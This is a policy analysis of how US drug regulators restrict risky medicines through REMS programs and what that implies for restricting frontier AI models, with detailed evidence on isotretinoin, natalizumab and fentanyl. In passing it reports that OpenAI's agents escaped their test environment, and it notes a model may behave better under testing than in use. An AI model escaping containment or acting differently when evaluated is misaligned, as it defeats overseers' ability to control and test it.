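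When a test request gets through, the regulator has to decide how serious the failure is. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass by how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. A bypass that gives people only what an older public model already offers would score low on the first measure and would be a weak reason to tighten the restriction.

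## How do US drug regulators restrict a medicine without withdrawing it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require safety programs, called REMS, for risky drugs. Under these programs, drug companies already run many of the controls that a restricted AI developer would need, such as lists of verified users, approved distributors and checks before each use. Congress created REMS in 2007, after the FDA had used similar restrictions to bring back two drugs that their makers had withdrawn.

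### Two medicines that came back

The FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for irritable bowel syndrome in February 2000. By November it had received reports of at least 49 cases of intestinal damage from reduced blood flow and 21 of serious complications of constipation, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. Some of these patients died. Woodcock (2000), who directed the FDA's drug centre, wrote in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered the maker, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted distribution program as an alternative to withdrawal. The program would have let severely affected patients keep taking the drug under close monitoring, but the company chose to withdraw it.

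Many people then wrote to the FDA about the need for an effective treatment. Alosetron returned with restricted distribution in June 2002, about 19 months after it left the market. A company can therefore turn a partial restriction into a complete one by refusing to serve a smaller market. An AI developer told to offer a model only to verified professionals might also withdraw it and leave the regulator to answer the complaints, especially if fees from the few customers who qualified would not cover the cost of checking them.

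Natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, had a similar history. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that the agency approved it in November 2004 and the manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005. Three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability. The FDA put the trials on hold and allowed one to resume a year later, after doctors re-examined the participants and found no more cases.

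In March 2006 the FDA consulted its advisory committee about natalizumab. Patients who knew that the drug could kill them strongly favoured its return, and the committee unanimously agreed, according to slides published by the National Academies. In June the FDA allowed it back only for relapsing multiple sclerosis and only without other drugs that affect the immune system, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed. Nobody could predict which patients would get PML, a brain infection, and there was no cure. The restrictions were meant to keep the drug for people with the most to gain and to find infections early.

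### What the 2007 law allows

The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. Before approving a drug, the FDA can require a REMS if it decides that the benefits would not otherwise outweigh the risks. It must consider:

- how many people are likely to use the drug, and for how long;
- how serious their disease is and how much the drug should help;
- how serious the side effects are, and how common such problems are anyway;
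- whether the active ingredient is new.

To require a REMS after approval, the FDA also needs new safety information, such as clinical trial results or reports of side effects. The sponsor (the company that holds the approval) then normally has 120 days to propose one, and the FDA has 180 days to act on the proposal.

The mildest programs only inform people, through leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. The FDA must meet a stricter test to impose restrictions on prescribing, dispensing or use, which are called elements to assure safe use (ETASU). The drug must be effective, and the FDA must find that it could not approve the drug, or would withdraw it, without these restrictions. If the drug is already on sale without ETASU, the FDA must also find that milder measures would not be enough. RAPS's handbook *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes the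 view that REMS turned the FDA's binary decisions into "more tiered, nuanced controls".

The law also protects patients from excessive restrictions. ETASU must be proportionate to a specific serious risk listed on the label. They must not unduly burden access to the drug, particularly for patients who are seriously ill, live in rural areas or have functional limitations. Within 30 days of imposing them, the FDA must publish an explanation of how they will reduce the risk. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was not required to publish such an explanation when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

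Few drugs need a REMS. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021) reports that about 4% of drugs approved from 2014 to 2018 had one as a condition of approval. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* counted about 75 active programs in late 2014, of which 39 had ETASU. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) counted 61 in September 2019, of which 51 had ETASU. The total fell because the FDA ended most of the programs that only provided information, while the number with restrictions (ETASU) grew. The agency now posts a running count on its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*. When it launched the dashboard, the FDA had approved nearly 300 programs and more than 700 changes to them since 2008.

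### The six restrictions and their AI counterparts

The law lists six types of ETASU, which the FDA can combine. Most of the drug examples below come from Huynh and colleagues' list of programs. The example about observation after an injection comes from the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*.

| What the FDA can require | Drug example | Closest restriction on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
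| Training or certification of prescribers | Doctors learn about the risk of meningococcal infection before prescribing ravulizumab for a rare blood disease. | A trained administrator at each customer decides which staff may use a risky ability. |
| Certification of pharmacies and other dispensers | Only certified dispensers supply a long-acting form of buprenorphine, because patients might inject it into a vein. | Only approved cloud companies may resell the model. |
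| Use only in certain settings | Patients receive Zyprexa Relprevv, an antipsychotic injection, only where staff can observe them for three hours. | The model runs only on computers cut off from the internet. |
| Evidence of safe conditions | A patient has a pregnancy test before receiving thalidomide, which can cause birth defects. | A customer proves that it owns a network before the model tests the network's defences. |
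| Monitoring of each patient | Doctors watch for loss of vision in patients taking vigabatrin for epilepsy. | The developer logs and reviews each user's sessions. |
| Enrolment in a registry | Patients taking tolvaptan for kidney disease join a registry that tracks liver injury. | The developer keeps a register of users and of any incidents involving them. |

The rules for pharmacies are the easiest to apply to AI, since AI developers already sign contracts with resellers. Evidence of safe conditions is harder to obtain, because a customer's permission to test a system is hard to verify, unlike a pregnancy test, which a laboratory can confirm. A regulator could ask for technical proof that the customer controls the network, such as a code the customer places on it. Restricting the setting is also less dependable for AI. A hospital can keep a patient on site for three hours, but OpenAI's agents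 escaped from their test environment.

AI regulators can order a developer to block a dangerous ability with a classifier while leaving most of the model's other uses alone. No type of ETASU provides this option. The FDA can limit who takes natalizumab, but it cannot order Biogen to remove the risk of PML from the drug.

### One patient's treatment

Natalizumab's program, called TOUCH, combines several of these restrictions. Suppose a woman with relapsing multiple sclerosis wants to start the drug. The FDA's *TYSABRI® Risk Minimization Action Plan* summarises the program as it began in 2006 and sets out most of the steps.

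Her neurologist must first register with the program and agree to its rules. He confirms her diagnosis with an examination and a brain scan, explains the risk of PML and gives her a written guide. They both sign an enrolment form and send it to the manufacturer, which authorises her treatment. She can receive the drug only at a registered infusion centre, which gets it from a single distributor or a specialty pharmacy.

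A patient taking Tysabri (natalizumab) has an infusion once a month. Before each one, a nurse checks that her authorisation is current and that nobody has stopped her treatment. The nurse then gives her time to read the guide and asks about new symptoms and other medicines. If an answer is worrying, her neurologist has to approve the infusion. If the nurse cannot reach the neurologist, the patient goes home without the drug and makes another appointment, according to Biogen Idec's *Pre-infusion Patient Checklist*. The infusion takes an hour. Biogen's *Understanding Infusion Therapy with TYSABRI® (natalizumab)* says that she will stay for an hour of observation after each of her first 12 infusions. The centre sends the completed checklist to the manufacturer within a day.

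The neurologist examines her after three months, after six months and then every six months, when he also has to decide whether she should continue. Her authorisation has an expiry date. If he answered "No" on the form that Biogen Idec (2012) sent to doctors, the company told both her and the infusion centre to stop treatment. If she develops PML, he reports it to the company as soon as possible, and the company has 15 days to report a confirmed case to the FDA. He examines her once more six months after she stops taking the drug.

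The patient's permission ends unless a doctor renews it. Verified access to an AI model could work the same way, so that a security researcher who changed jobs would lose access to the model's extra abilities at the next renewal. The FDA also checks whether people get around the program. In a 2023 letter, it told the company to report how many patients received natalizumab without being enrolled, and to count home infusions separately. An AI developer could similarly report how many unverified accounts had reached a restricted version of its model.

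In the same year the FDA set out similar duties for Tyruko, Sandoz's rival version of natalizumab. The FDA says doctors who prescribe it must also enrol in a REMS. It also requires reports on a shared database that documents patients' earlier exposure to natalizumab, so a patient's history need not be lost when she changes brands. AI developers have no such shared record, and a user banned by one company for attempted hacking can open an account with another.

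The manufacturer, which earns money from every infusion, runs the whole program. The FDA mostly sees the manufacturer's reports, although *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2020) allows agency inspectors to examine how a sponsor carries out a REMS. TOUCH has lasted 20 years, and it still appeared among the warnings when Biogen (2025) revised the drug's label.

### Assessments, penalties and appeals

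A sponsor must assess its REMS 18 months after approval, again by the end of three years, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments, or end them after three years if the sponsor is managing the risks adequately. Each assessment must cover how far the program is meeting its goals and whether any part should change. Under its internal policy, the FDA (2024) then judges for itself whether the goals are being met. Whether the programs make drugs safer is harder to judge, because the assessments often measure activity more than health.

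If the sponsor breaks the rules, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in one proceeding. A sponsor that continues the violation after a written warning owes $250,000 for the first 30 days, $500,000 for the next 30 and $1 million for each 30 days after that, up to a total of $10 million. These figures come from the penalty section printed with the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* and are not adjusted for inflation. In setting a fine, the FDA considers how culpable the sponsor was, its past violations and, for a continuing violation, its efforts to correct the problem. The sponsor can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

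The escalation resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but it stops early. A sponsor that ignored the warning would reach the maximum after about 11 months and then owe nothing more in that proceeding. In the worked example above, where a developer gains $200 million from a breach, a $10 million fine would be far too small to deter the developer, even if it were certain to be imposed. These fines also apply only to the sponsor, so the sponsor has to police doctors and pharmacies itself, mainly by refusing to supply those that do not comply.

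In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe a stronger reason for drug companies to cooperate. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on the FDA to approve its next product. A company the agency trusts may get that approval sooner. Frontier developers also depend on new products, but in the United States they do not need a regulator's permission to release them.

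Sponsors can dispute the details of a REMS, but not the decision to require one, before the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and health practitioners. FDA employees who reviewed the drug may not sit on the board for that case. The board hears both sides, and the FDA publishes a transcript within 90 days. The agency normally has to decide within a week of receiving the board's recommendation. Anthropic had no comparable process in June 2026.

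### How a REMS changes or ends

A drug's sponsor can propose changes to the restrictions at any time if it gives adequate reasons. The FDA can also require changes to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks or to reduce the burden on the health system. If the agency misses its deadline, the existing restrictions stay in force until it decides.

The FDA loosened alosetron's restrictions in stages. The REMS it approved in 2010 required doctors to train and enrol, and patients to sign a form acknowledging the risks. Pharmacies could fill only paper prescriptions with a sticker meant to show that the doctor had complied. In 2016 the FDA made the training voluntary and dropped the sticker. It then monitored the effects and ended the program in 2023.

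The agency gave several reasons for thinking that this was safe:

- reports of serious harm had been stable since 2002, and severe outcomes had not increased;
- medical records from 2016 to 2020 showed intestinal damage at about the rate stated on the label;
- the number of patients was falling, and alternative treatments existed;
- surveyed doctors still understood the risks, although fewer of them took the training.

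This evidence supports ending the program more strongly than it supports the program itself. If loosening the rules made no visible difference, the old rules may have been unnecessary for some time, or doctors may have kept the habits the program taught them. Loosening one part first was still a sensible way to test whether the rules were still needed. An AI regulator could likewise drop one condition and watch for incidents before dropping the next.

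The FDA also changes programs to make them less burdensome. In November 2026 it required looser rules for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). Some patients can now take pregnancy tests at home, and certain patient surveys have ended. The changes match the rules for a newer drug, iberdomide. Consistent rules for similar drugs are useful because doctors may otherwise choose the drug with less paperwork instead of the best one for the patient.

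### From a risky drug to a company at fault

The factors that the FDA must consider before requiring a REMS do not include the sponsor's conduct. A company that broke its reporting duties can therefore sell a safe drug without a REMS, even though the strictest program can apply to a company that did nothing wrong. The law punishes misconduct with fines instead. An AI regulator can therefore learn from REMS how to design and lift a restriction, but not whether the threat of one deters misconduct.

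Even as a model for precautions, REMS have an advantage that AI mostly lacks, because independent professionals help decide who gets access. The neurologist in the natalizumab program does not work for the manufacturer, can examine the patient and has a medical licence to lose. For most AI users, the developer or a customer's administrator decides who qualifies, and both may benefit from wider access. A regulator could use existing professions in a few fields, for example by having university biosafety officers approve access for virologists, but ordinary programming has no equivalent profession.

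A drug also has defined uses. A brain scan can help confirm that a patient has multiple sclerosis, but few requests to an AI model come with such evidence of their purpose. Restrictions like ETASU therefore suit one dangerous ability better than a whole general-purpose model.

The person at risk is different too. The natalizumab patient accepts a danger to herself and has good reason to report symptoms honestly, while someone who uses a model to attack a hospital harms other people and will lie to get access. Sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy drug, is a closer comparison because its REMS has to deal with people misusing the drug or diverting it to others. Results from programs with cooperative patients probably overstate how well the same checks would stop determined attackers.

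REMS procedures are slow compared with AI development. The normal deadlines for a drug already on sale add up to 300 days, although the FDA can shorten the sponsor's part of that time. By the first required assessment, 18 months after a restriction began, open-weight models would probably have caught up with the restricted model.

### Why FDA-style approval fits frontier AI poorly

The FDA can insist on a REMS because it can also refuse or withdraw approval. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether that power would work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may move to the next stage, such as selling it.

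Such a system needs a stable product to approve. A molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients. But customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. A failed drug is also harmless on a shelf, while thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it, which approval at launch may come too late to prevent.

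Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. For example, many medicines strain the liver, and doctors can measure how often. But some dangers from AI have no known probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety testing for AI with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may behave better during a test than in actual use.

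Enforcement is another weakness. Drug trials are difficult to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and registered products. An AI developer can do much of its work in private, although the large amount of computing power needed to train a frontier model may make that work detectable. Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules, and the resulting harm may cross borders. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

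These objections are weaker against a narrow restriction than against approval of a whole model. A regulator that has seen a model write working attacks can limit that ability without first estimating every other danger. But the regulator still has to define the product, because an order that names one model may not cover a retrained version.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet for AI, but they do not rule it out. They point out that the FDA's powers developed over decades. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. In their view, lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could likewise help regulators learn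 which risks to measure and how. Countries could try different rules without necessarily competing to have the weakest, since European drug regulation gradually moved towards the stricter American model.

They also acknowledge that learning from crises is dangerous. Crises helped give the FDA its powers, but the worst AI accidents might be much harder to recover from.

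## Do REMS programs make drugs safer?

Some REMS restrictions change how doctors use a drug, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent injuries. The FDA has too little data to judge many of the programs. Researchers who looked more closely at the programs for an acne drug and two anaemia drugs found no clear gain over earlier measures.

### The 2013 review

The main official review is *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013), by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the US health department that includes the FDA. The inspectors examined 49 programs whose sponsors had to submit at least one assessment by the end of 2011. They counted what the FDA's own reviewers had concluded and did not judge the programs themselves.

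| FDA reviewers' conclusion | All 49 programs | The 19 programs with ETASU |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting all goals | 7 | 1 |
| Not meeting all goals | 21 | 8 |
| Unable to tell | 17 | 8 |
| No conclusion stated | 4 | 2 |

A program with several goals counted as falling short if it missed one, so the table does not show that only seven programs worked. The missed goals mostly concerned knowledge. Reviewers found that patients knew too little about the risks in 14 of the 21 programs that fell short, and that prescribers knew too little in 12. A patient who forgets a warning may still be safer because her doctor had to order a blood test, and a program could inform everyone without preventing any injuries.

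The FDA reached no verdict on another 21 programs, most often because the sponsor had left something out. Of all 49 assessments, 23 lacked information the FDA had requested. One sponsor, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost permission to dispense its drug for breaking the rules. The FDA had no power to punish such omissions, and its reviewers recommended telling only six of the 23 sponsors that their assessments were incomplete. Some assessments came too early to show anything, and others relied on surveys that were too small or badly designed.

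The inspectors also found that the FDA had no reliable way to measure whether a program worked. The law required it to evaluate the restrictions on at least one drug each year, but by the end of 2011 it had done this only once, for isotretinoin, although 32 programs had such restrictions. The review is therefore stronger evidence that data were missing than that the programs failed. The lack of data is still a serious fault, because a regulator that cannot tell whether a restriction works has no sound basis for tightening or ending it.

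Some of this has changed. Since 2012 the law has required every assessment to address each of the program's goals. In March 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General marked as implemented its recommendations that the FDA review assessments on time and seek the power to enforce its requests for information. This means the FDA sought that power, but not necessarily that Congress granted it. Data were still lacking in March 2023, when the FDA asked outside advisers about loosening the isotretinoin program. MDedge reports that the advisers repeatedly cited this problem as they voted. According to Citeline's *iPLEDGE REMS*, they wanted to know, among other things, why patients were not joining the pregnancy registry.

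### Isotretinoin before and after iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin, first sold in 1982 as Accutane, treats severe acne very effectively but causes severe birth defects. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) describes how American programs to prevent pregnancies among women taking the drug became stricter over more than 20 years. From 1988, doctors were supposed to give each woman a pregnancy test and have her choose two forms of birth control, but nobody enforced this. One evaluation found 3.4 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment, and a later one found 2.8.

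The next program, SMART, began in 2002. Pharmacists could fill a prescription only if it carried a yellow sticker, which the doctor attached to certify that the patient had met the conditions. But doctors could attach the sticker without doing the required pregnancy tests, and 34% of women who could become pregnant did not get both tests. The pregnancy rate did not fall substantially.

In March 2006, iPLEDGE replaced reliance on a doctor's signed promise, as under SMART, with a check that pharmacists could not skip. Comparing the two programs therefore shows what enforcement adds. iPLEDGE required doctors, patients, pharmacies and wholesalers to register in one database. Every month, the doctor enters a negative pregnancy test, and the patient names her two forms of contraception and answers questions about the risk. The pharmacist can dispense the drug only if the system shows that both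 have completed these steps. The program predates the REMS law and later became a REMS.

The best direct comparison comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) followed 8,344 women through 9,912 courses of isotretinoin over four years, two under the earlier program and two under iPLEDGE. They confirmed pregnancies from medical charts and found 29 in which the fetus had been exposed to the drug. The rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.69). The estimated risk was 24% lower under iPLEDGE, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 61% higher. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* (Khiali, Gharekhani and Entezari-Maleki, 2018) wrongly describes this decrease as significant.

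The Kaiser study was too small to show that iPLEDGE failed. By a standard approximation, a study with 29 exposures has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the program cuts the risk by about 65%. Detecting a 24% reduction with the same probability would take roughly 420 exposures. *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure* (Shin, Niu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier analysis of Kaiser's Southern California patients, reported that the risk fell by 55% among women under 21 and rose by 46% among older women. Both estimates are unstable because they came from a total of 14 exposures, and the published margins of error look far too narrow for so few.

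Kaiser was also an unusual place to test iPLEDGE because it ran its own isotretinoin program. That program documented a pregnancy test each time a pharmacy dispensed the drug, according to *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011). A stricter national program may have made less difference there than elsewhere, although Kaiser's rate under SMART was similar to the earlier national figures.

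### Reported pregnancies from 2006 to 2017

Reports to the FDA cover the whole country, but they are harder to interpret. Tkachenko and colleagues counted 6,740 reported pregnancies among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017, including 4,647 after iPLEDGE began, according to MDedge. The number peaked at 768 in 2006, and after 2011 it stayed between 218 and 310 a year, according to BWH Bulletin's *Despite Risks, Pregnancies Persist Among Women Taking Acne Drug* (2019). A drop in the number of patients cannot explain all of the fall, because the pregnancy rate also changed. M3 India's *US Food and Drug Administration reports of pregnancy and pregnancy-related adverse events* (2019) gives the highest rate as 0.65% (768 of 117,784 women) and the lowest as 0.33% (388 of 115,925).

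Reported pregnancies peaked in 2006, iPLEDGE's first year. That peak may reflect better counting, because a system that tests every woman monthly will probably uncover pregnancies that nobody would have reported before. The later decline therefore doesn't establish that iPLEDGE halved the risk. It may also have come from the nationwide fall in teenage pregnancy or the growing use of long-acting contraceptives. In an editorial summarised in MDedge's *iPledge*, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler suggested "reporting fatigue" as another possible cause, meaning that doctors may have tired of filing reports. John Barbieri, who co-wrote the study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that iPLEDGE "may not be deterring pregnancies", though the reports can't establish that either.

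The manufacturers' industry group, IPMG, offers more specific evidence of a benefit. Its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023) says that the program prevented at least 516 pregnancies from being exposed to the drug in its first 16 years, all among registered women whose first screening test had been negative. Doctors would have caught some of these pregnancies without iPLEDGE. If a third of the women would have missed a test, as under SMART, enforcement prevented about 175 exposures, or 11 a year. That is a real benefit, but small compared with the 200 to 300 pregnancies still reported each year.

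Testing before treatment could not have prevented most exposures, because under SMART only about 13% of exposed pregnancies had begun before the woman started the drug. Another 32% occurred in the month after she stopped, when many patients lose contact with the program. Monthly tests during treatment detect a pregnancy only after the fetus has been exposed. Steven Feldman, who argued the sceptical side in Abroms and colleagues' debate, worried that frequent testing might give some patients false confidence. Logs of an AI model's use are similarly limited, because a developer may find an attack in them only after it has happened.

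### Canada and Europe

Canada relied on a voluntary program with similar advice. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* (Mohammadhassanzadeh, Sketris and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study of 59,271 women in four provinces from 1996 to 2011. The study found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. It reports rates per woman, while Shin and colleagues report them per course of treatment. Many women take more than one course, so this difference makes Canada's rate look worse. The table recalculates both rates.

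| | Pregnancies per 1,000 women | Pregnancies per 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, SMART and iPLEDGE combined | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Canada, voluntary program | 3.1–6.2 | 1.8–3.6 |

The Kaiser rates fall within the Canadian range on either measure, so the American programs are unlikely to have a very large advantage. The comparison could still miss a moderate one, because the Canadian researchers identified pregnancies from administrative records, while Kaiser's confirmed them in patients' charts. The two studies also covered different years, and women in the two countries may differ in age and access to contraception.

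European figures vary even more. Khiali and colleagues cite a review that put the rate at 0.2 to 1.0 per 1,000 women, even though only 6% to 26% of prescriptions followed the European pregnancy prevention program. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Estonian study of treatment from 2017 to 2020 found 6.6 per 1,000. Differences in counting probably explain much of this gap.

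Brzeziński and colleagues recently compared stricter and looser versions of the European program among 569 young women in Poland. Some of the women had to see a gynaecologist every month before getting a new prescription. None of the women became pregnant, but a group of this size would have no pregnancies about 18% of the time even if the rate were 3 per 1,000. All the women also received counselling and a pregnancy test before treatment, so the study cannot show what would happen without a program. The 27 women who stopped treatment early were all in the strictest group, which may reflect closer monitoring or the burden of the visits.

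### The anaemia drugs

Epoetin and darbepoetin stimulate the body to make red blood cells. Doctors gave them widely to cancer patients with anaemia until trials showed that they could speed tumour growth and shorten lives. In 2007 the FDA added its most serious type of warning, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited when it would pay for the drugs. A REMS introduced in 2010 required doctors and hospitals to become certified, and required doctor and patient to sign a form before treatment.

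*Changes in Erythropoiesis Stimulating Agent Use* (2020) examined records from a large commercial insurer. Over the study period, the number of cancer patients starting darbepoetin each month fell by 73%, from 119 to 32 per 100,000. Use was already falling before the REMS began, and the researchers found no significant change in its level or trend when the program started or when enforcement began a year later. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the program's effect. Around half of new users still started treatment with blood counts above the recommended limit.

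*Trends in Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agent Use and Blood Transfusions for Chemotherapy-Induced Anemia* (Vega, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used Medicare data on nearly 1.8 million chemotherapy patients. The share of treatment episodes that included one of the drugs fell by nine percentage points before the REMS began and did not change significantly after the FDA removed it in 2017. The FDA's own analysis, described in its *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, also found that the program had added little to the earlier measures.

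These studies show that this REMS was largely redundant, but they don't show that restrictions on prescribers never work. The warnings and Medicare's payment limits had already changed what doctors did, and both remained in force afterwards. A regulator could likewise wrongly credit its restriction on an AI model for a fall in attacks that had begun when software makers fixed the flaws.

Both insurance studies measured prescribing. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, also looked at blood clots and deaths among American veterans with cancer. Neither clots nor deaths fell after the warnings or the REMS, even though epoetin use dropped from 22% of anaemic chemotherapy patients to 1%. This is limited evidence of failure, because any benefit could have been too small to detect. If a drug raises the risk of death by 10% and 22%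 of patients take it, ending its use would reduce deaths by only about 2%, which would be hard to see among people already seriously ill with cancer. After the REMS, doctors began treatment at lower blood counts, which suggests that they were saving the drugs for patients with worse anaemia.

### Eltrombopag and the difference between use and safety

Eltrombopag and romiplostim treat a disorder in which patients have too few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The FDA initially restricted both drugs, then lifted the restrictions. *Are risk evaluation and mitigation strategies associated with less off-label use* (2014) found that doctors almost always prescribed them for approved purposes while the restrictions lasted. Afterwards, more hepatitis C patients received eltrombopag, which the FDA had not yet approved for them. Unapproved use of eltrombopag rose about 13 times as much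 as approved use, although the study included only 117 new users of the drug.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a REMS can restrict what people do with a product, though growing medical interest in using eltrombopag for hepatitis C may explain part of the increase. The FDA later approved that use, so the restriction may have kept a useful treatment from some patients. A regulator that measured only the reduction in unapproved use would have counted this as a success. Likewise, a fall in the number of people using an AI model for security work would not show that the public was safer.

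Other programs have had mixed results. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which opioid overdoses fell after a REMS began, though the study could not separate the program's effect from that of other efforts against overdoses. Sarpatwari and colleagues also interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed natalizumab or one of three other restricted drugs. Most thought the programs had little effect on their practice, often because they would have done the same tests anyway. But 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, where doctors probably need such reminders least. Several thought the rules helped colleagues who rarely treated the disease, so a program could have little effect on average and still prevent mistakes by doctors with less expertise.

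### How to measure a restriction's effect

Evaluators often have no baseline. Of the 199 programs that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2011, 74 were in place before the drug went on sale, so evaluators had no earlier period to compare with. Even for isotretinoin, which had been on the market for decades, the FDA and the manufacturers told the 2011 evaluation meeting that they lacked data on how people had used it before the program. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by collecting data before it imposes a restriction, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

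The lack of a comparison group is harder to solve, because a REMS usually applies to every patient in the country at once. Ethical rules can also make a REMS hard to study. According to *The REMS Publication Paradox*, research ethics boards may refuse to review a mandatory program as research, since patients should not have to join a study to get treatment.

An interrupted time series, the method used for the anaemia drugs, partly makes up for this. Researchers project the earlier trend forward and check whether the results depart from it when the restriction starts. This prevents them from crediting the restriction with a decline that was already under way. The method does not help if another measure starts in the same month.

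Comparison with a place that lacks the restriction can solve that problem, provided the other measure affects both places. Suppose injuries fall from 4 to 3 per 1,000 patients in a country with a restriction, and from 4 to 3.5 in a similar country without one. The restriction's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, 0.5 per 1,000, rather than the full 1. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Drops Restricted Access Requirement For Amgen’s Nplate And GSK’s Promacta* mentions a proposal to use foreign markets as comparisons when the FDA changes a REMS. Canada might have served as the comparison for isotretinoin, since its pregnancy rate stayed flat from 1996 to 2011, but researchers would have had to count American pregnancies by the same method over the same years.

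A regulator could also create its own comparison by introducing a new requirement at randomly chosen clinics first and extending it to the rest over the following year. Everyone would eventually have the same protection, and the regulator could compare the first clinics with those still waiting. It could also lift restrictions this way. Loosening alosetron's rules in stages gave the FDA useful evidence, and random timing would have made that evidence stronger.

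None of these designs works if injuries go unreported, so researchers need records that don't depend on anyone choosing to file a report, such as pharmacy data linked to hospital charts. They also need enough patients, which for a rare injury may mean combining records from several health systems.

AI developers could run some of these tests more easily than drug companies, because they already log requests and can change a safeguard for a random group of accounts. They would still struggle to count the attacks a restriction prevented, since serious attacks are rare and attackers hide them. A regulator could not test deterrence this way, because there are too few frontier developers to compare in groups.

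## Do companies, doctors and pharmacies comply with REMS?

Compliance with REMS is often partial, and tends to be weakest where nobody checks a rule before the patient gets the drug. The most complete evidence is on fast-acting fentanyl. Thousands of patients received it in violation of the program's main safety rule, even though their doctors had enrolled and taken the required training.

### A safety rule that relied on a signature

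Fast-acting fentanyl comes in lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. It is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine and can fatally slow the breathing of someone who is not used to opioids. The FDA approved it only for sudden bouts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. The program counts patients as opioid-tolerant if they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

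From March 2012, one REMS covered all these products. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement with their doctor, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. At first, the agreement included the doctor's statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". The manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, so the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood the definition of opioid tolerance. A doctor could then sign truthfully and still prescribe fentanyl to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

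### Compliance that improved and was still poor

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined Medicare prescriptions for the drug from 2010 to 2014. One of the researchers worked at the FDA. Before the program, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% (95% confidence interval 6% to 36%) when the program began, and then by about 2% a month.

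These declines are relative, so a starting share of 30% would fall to about 23% immediately and to about 18% after a further year. The program would have prevented many dangerous prescriptions, but nearly one new patient in five would still have started the drug without known tolerance. A regulator would call the program a success or a failure depending on whether it looked only at the trend or only at the level.

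Total prescriptions of fast-acting fentanyl fell by 27% at the start of the program. Opioid prescribing as a whole did not drop, so the program probably caused the fall. But prescriptions fell equally for patients with and without cancer, which suggests that the paperwork discouraged suitable and unsuitable use alike. About a year later prescriptions began to rise again and nearly returned to their earlier level, even though fewer doctors were writing them. The rise coincided with growing sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose maker helped doctors and patients through the program's requirements.

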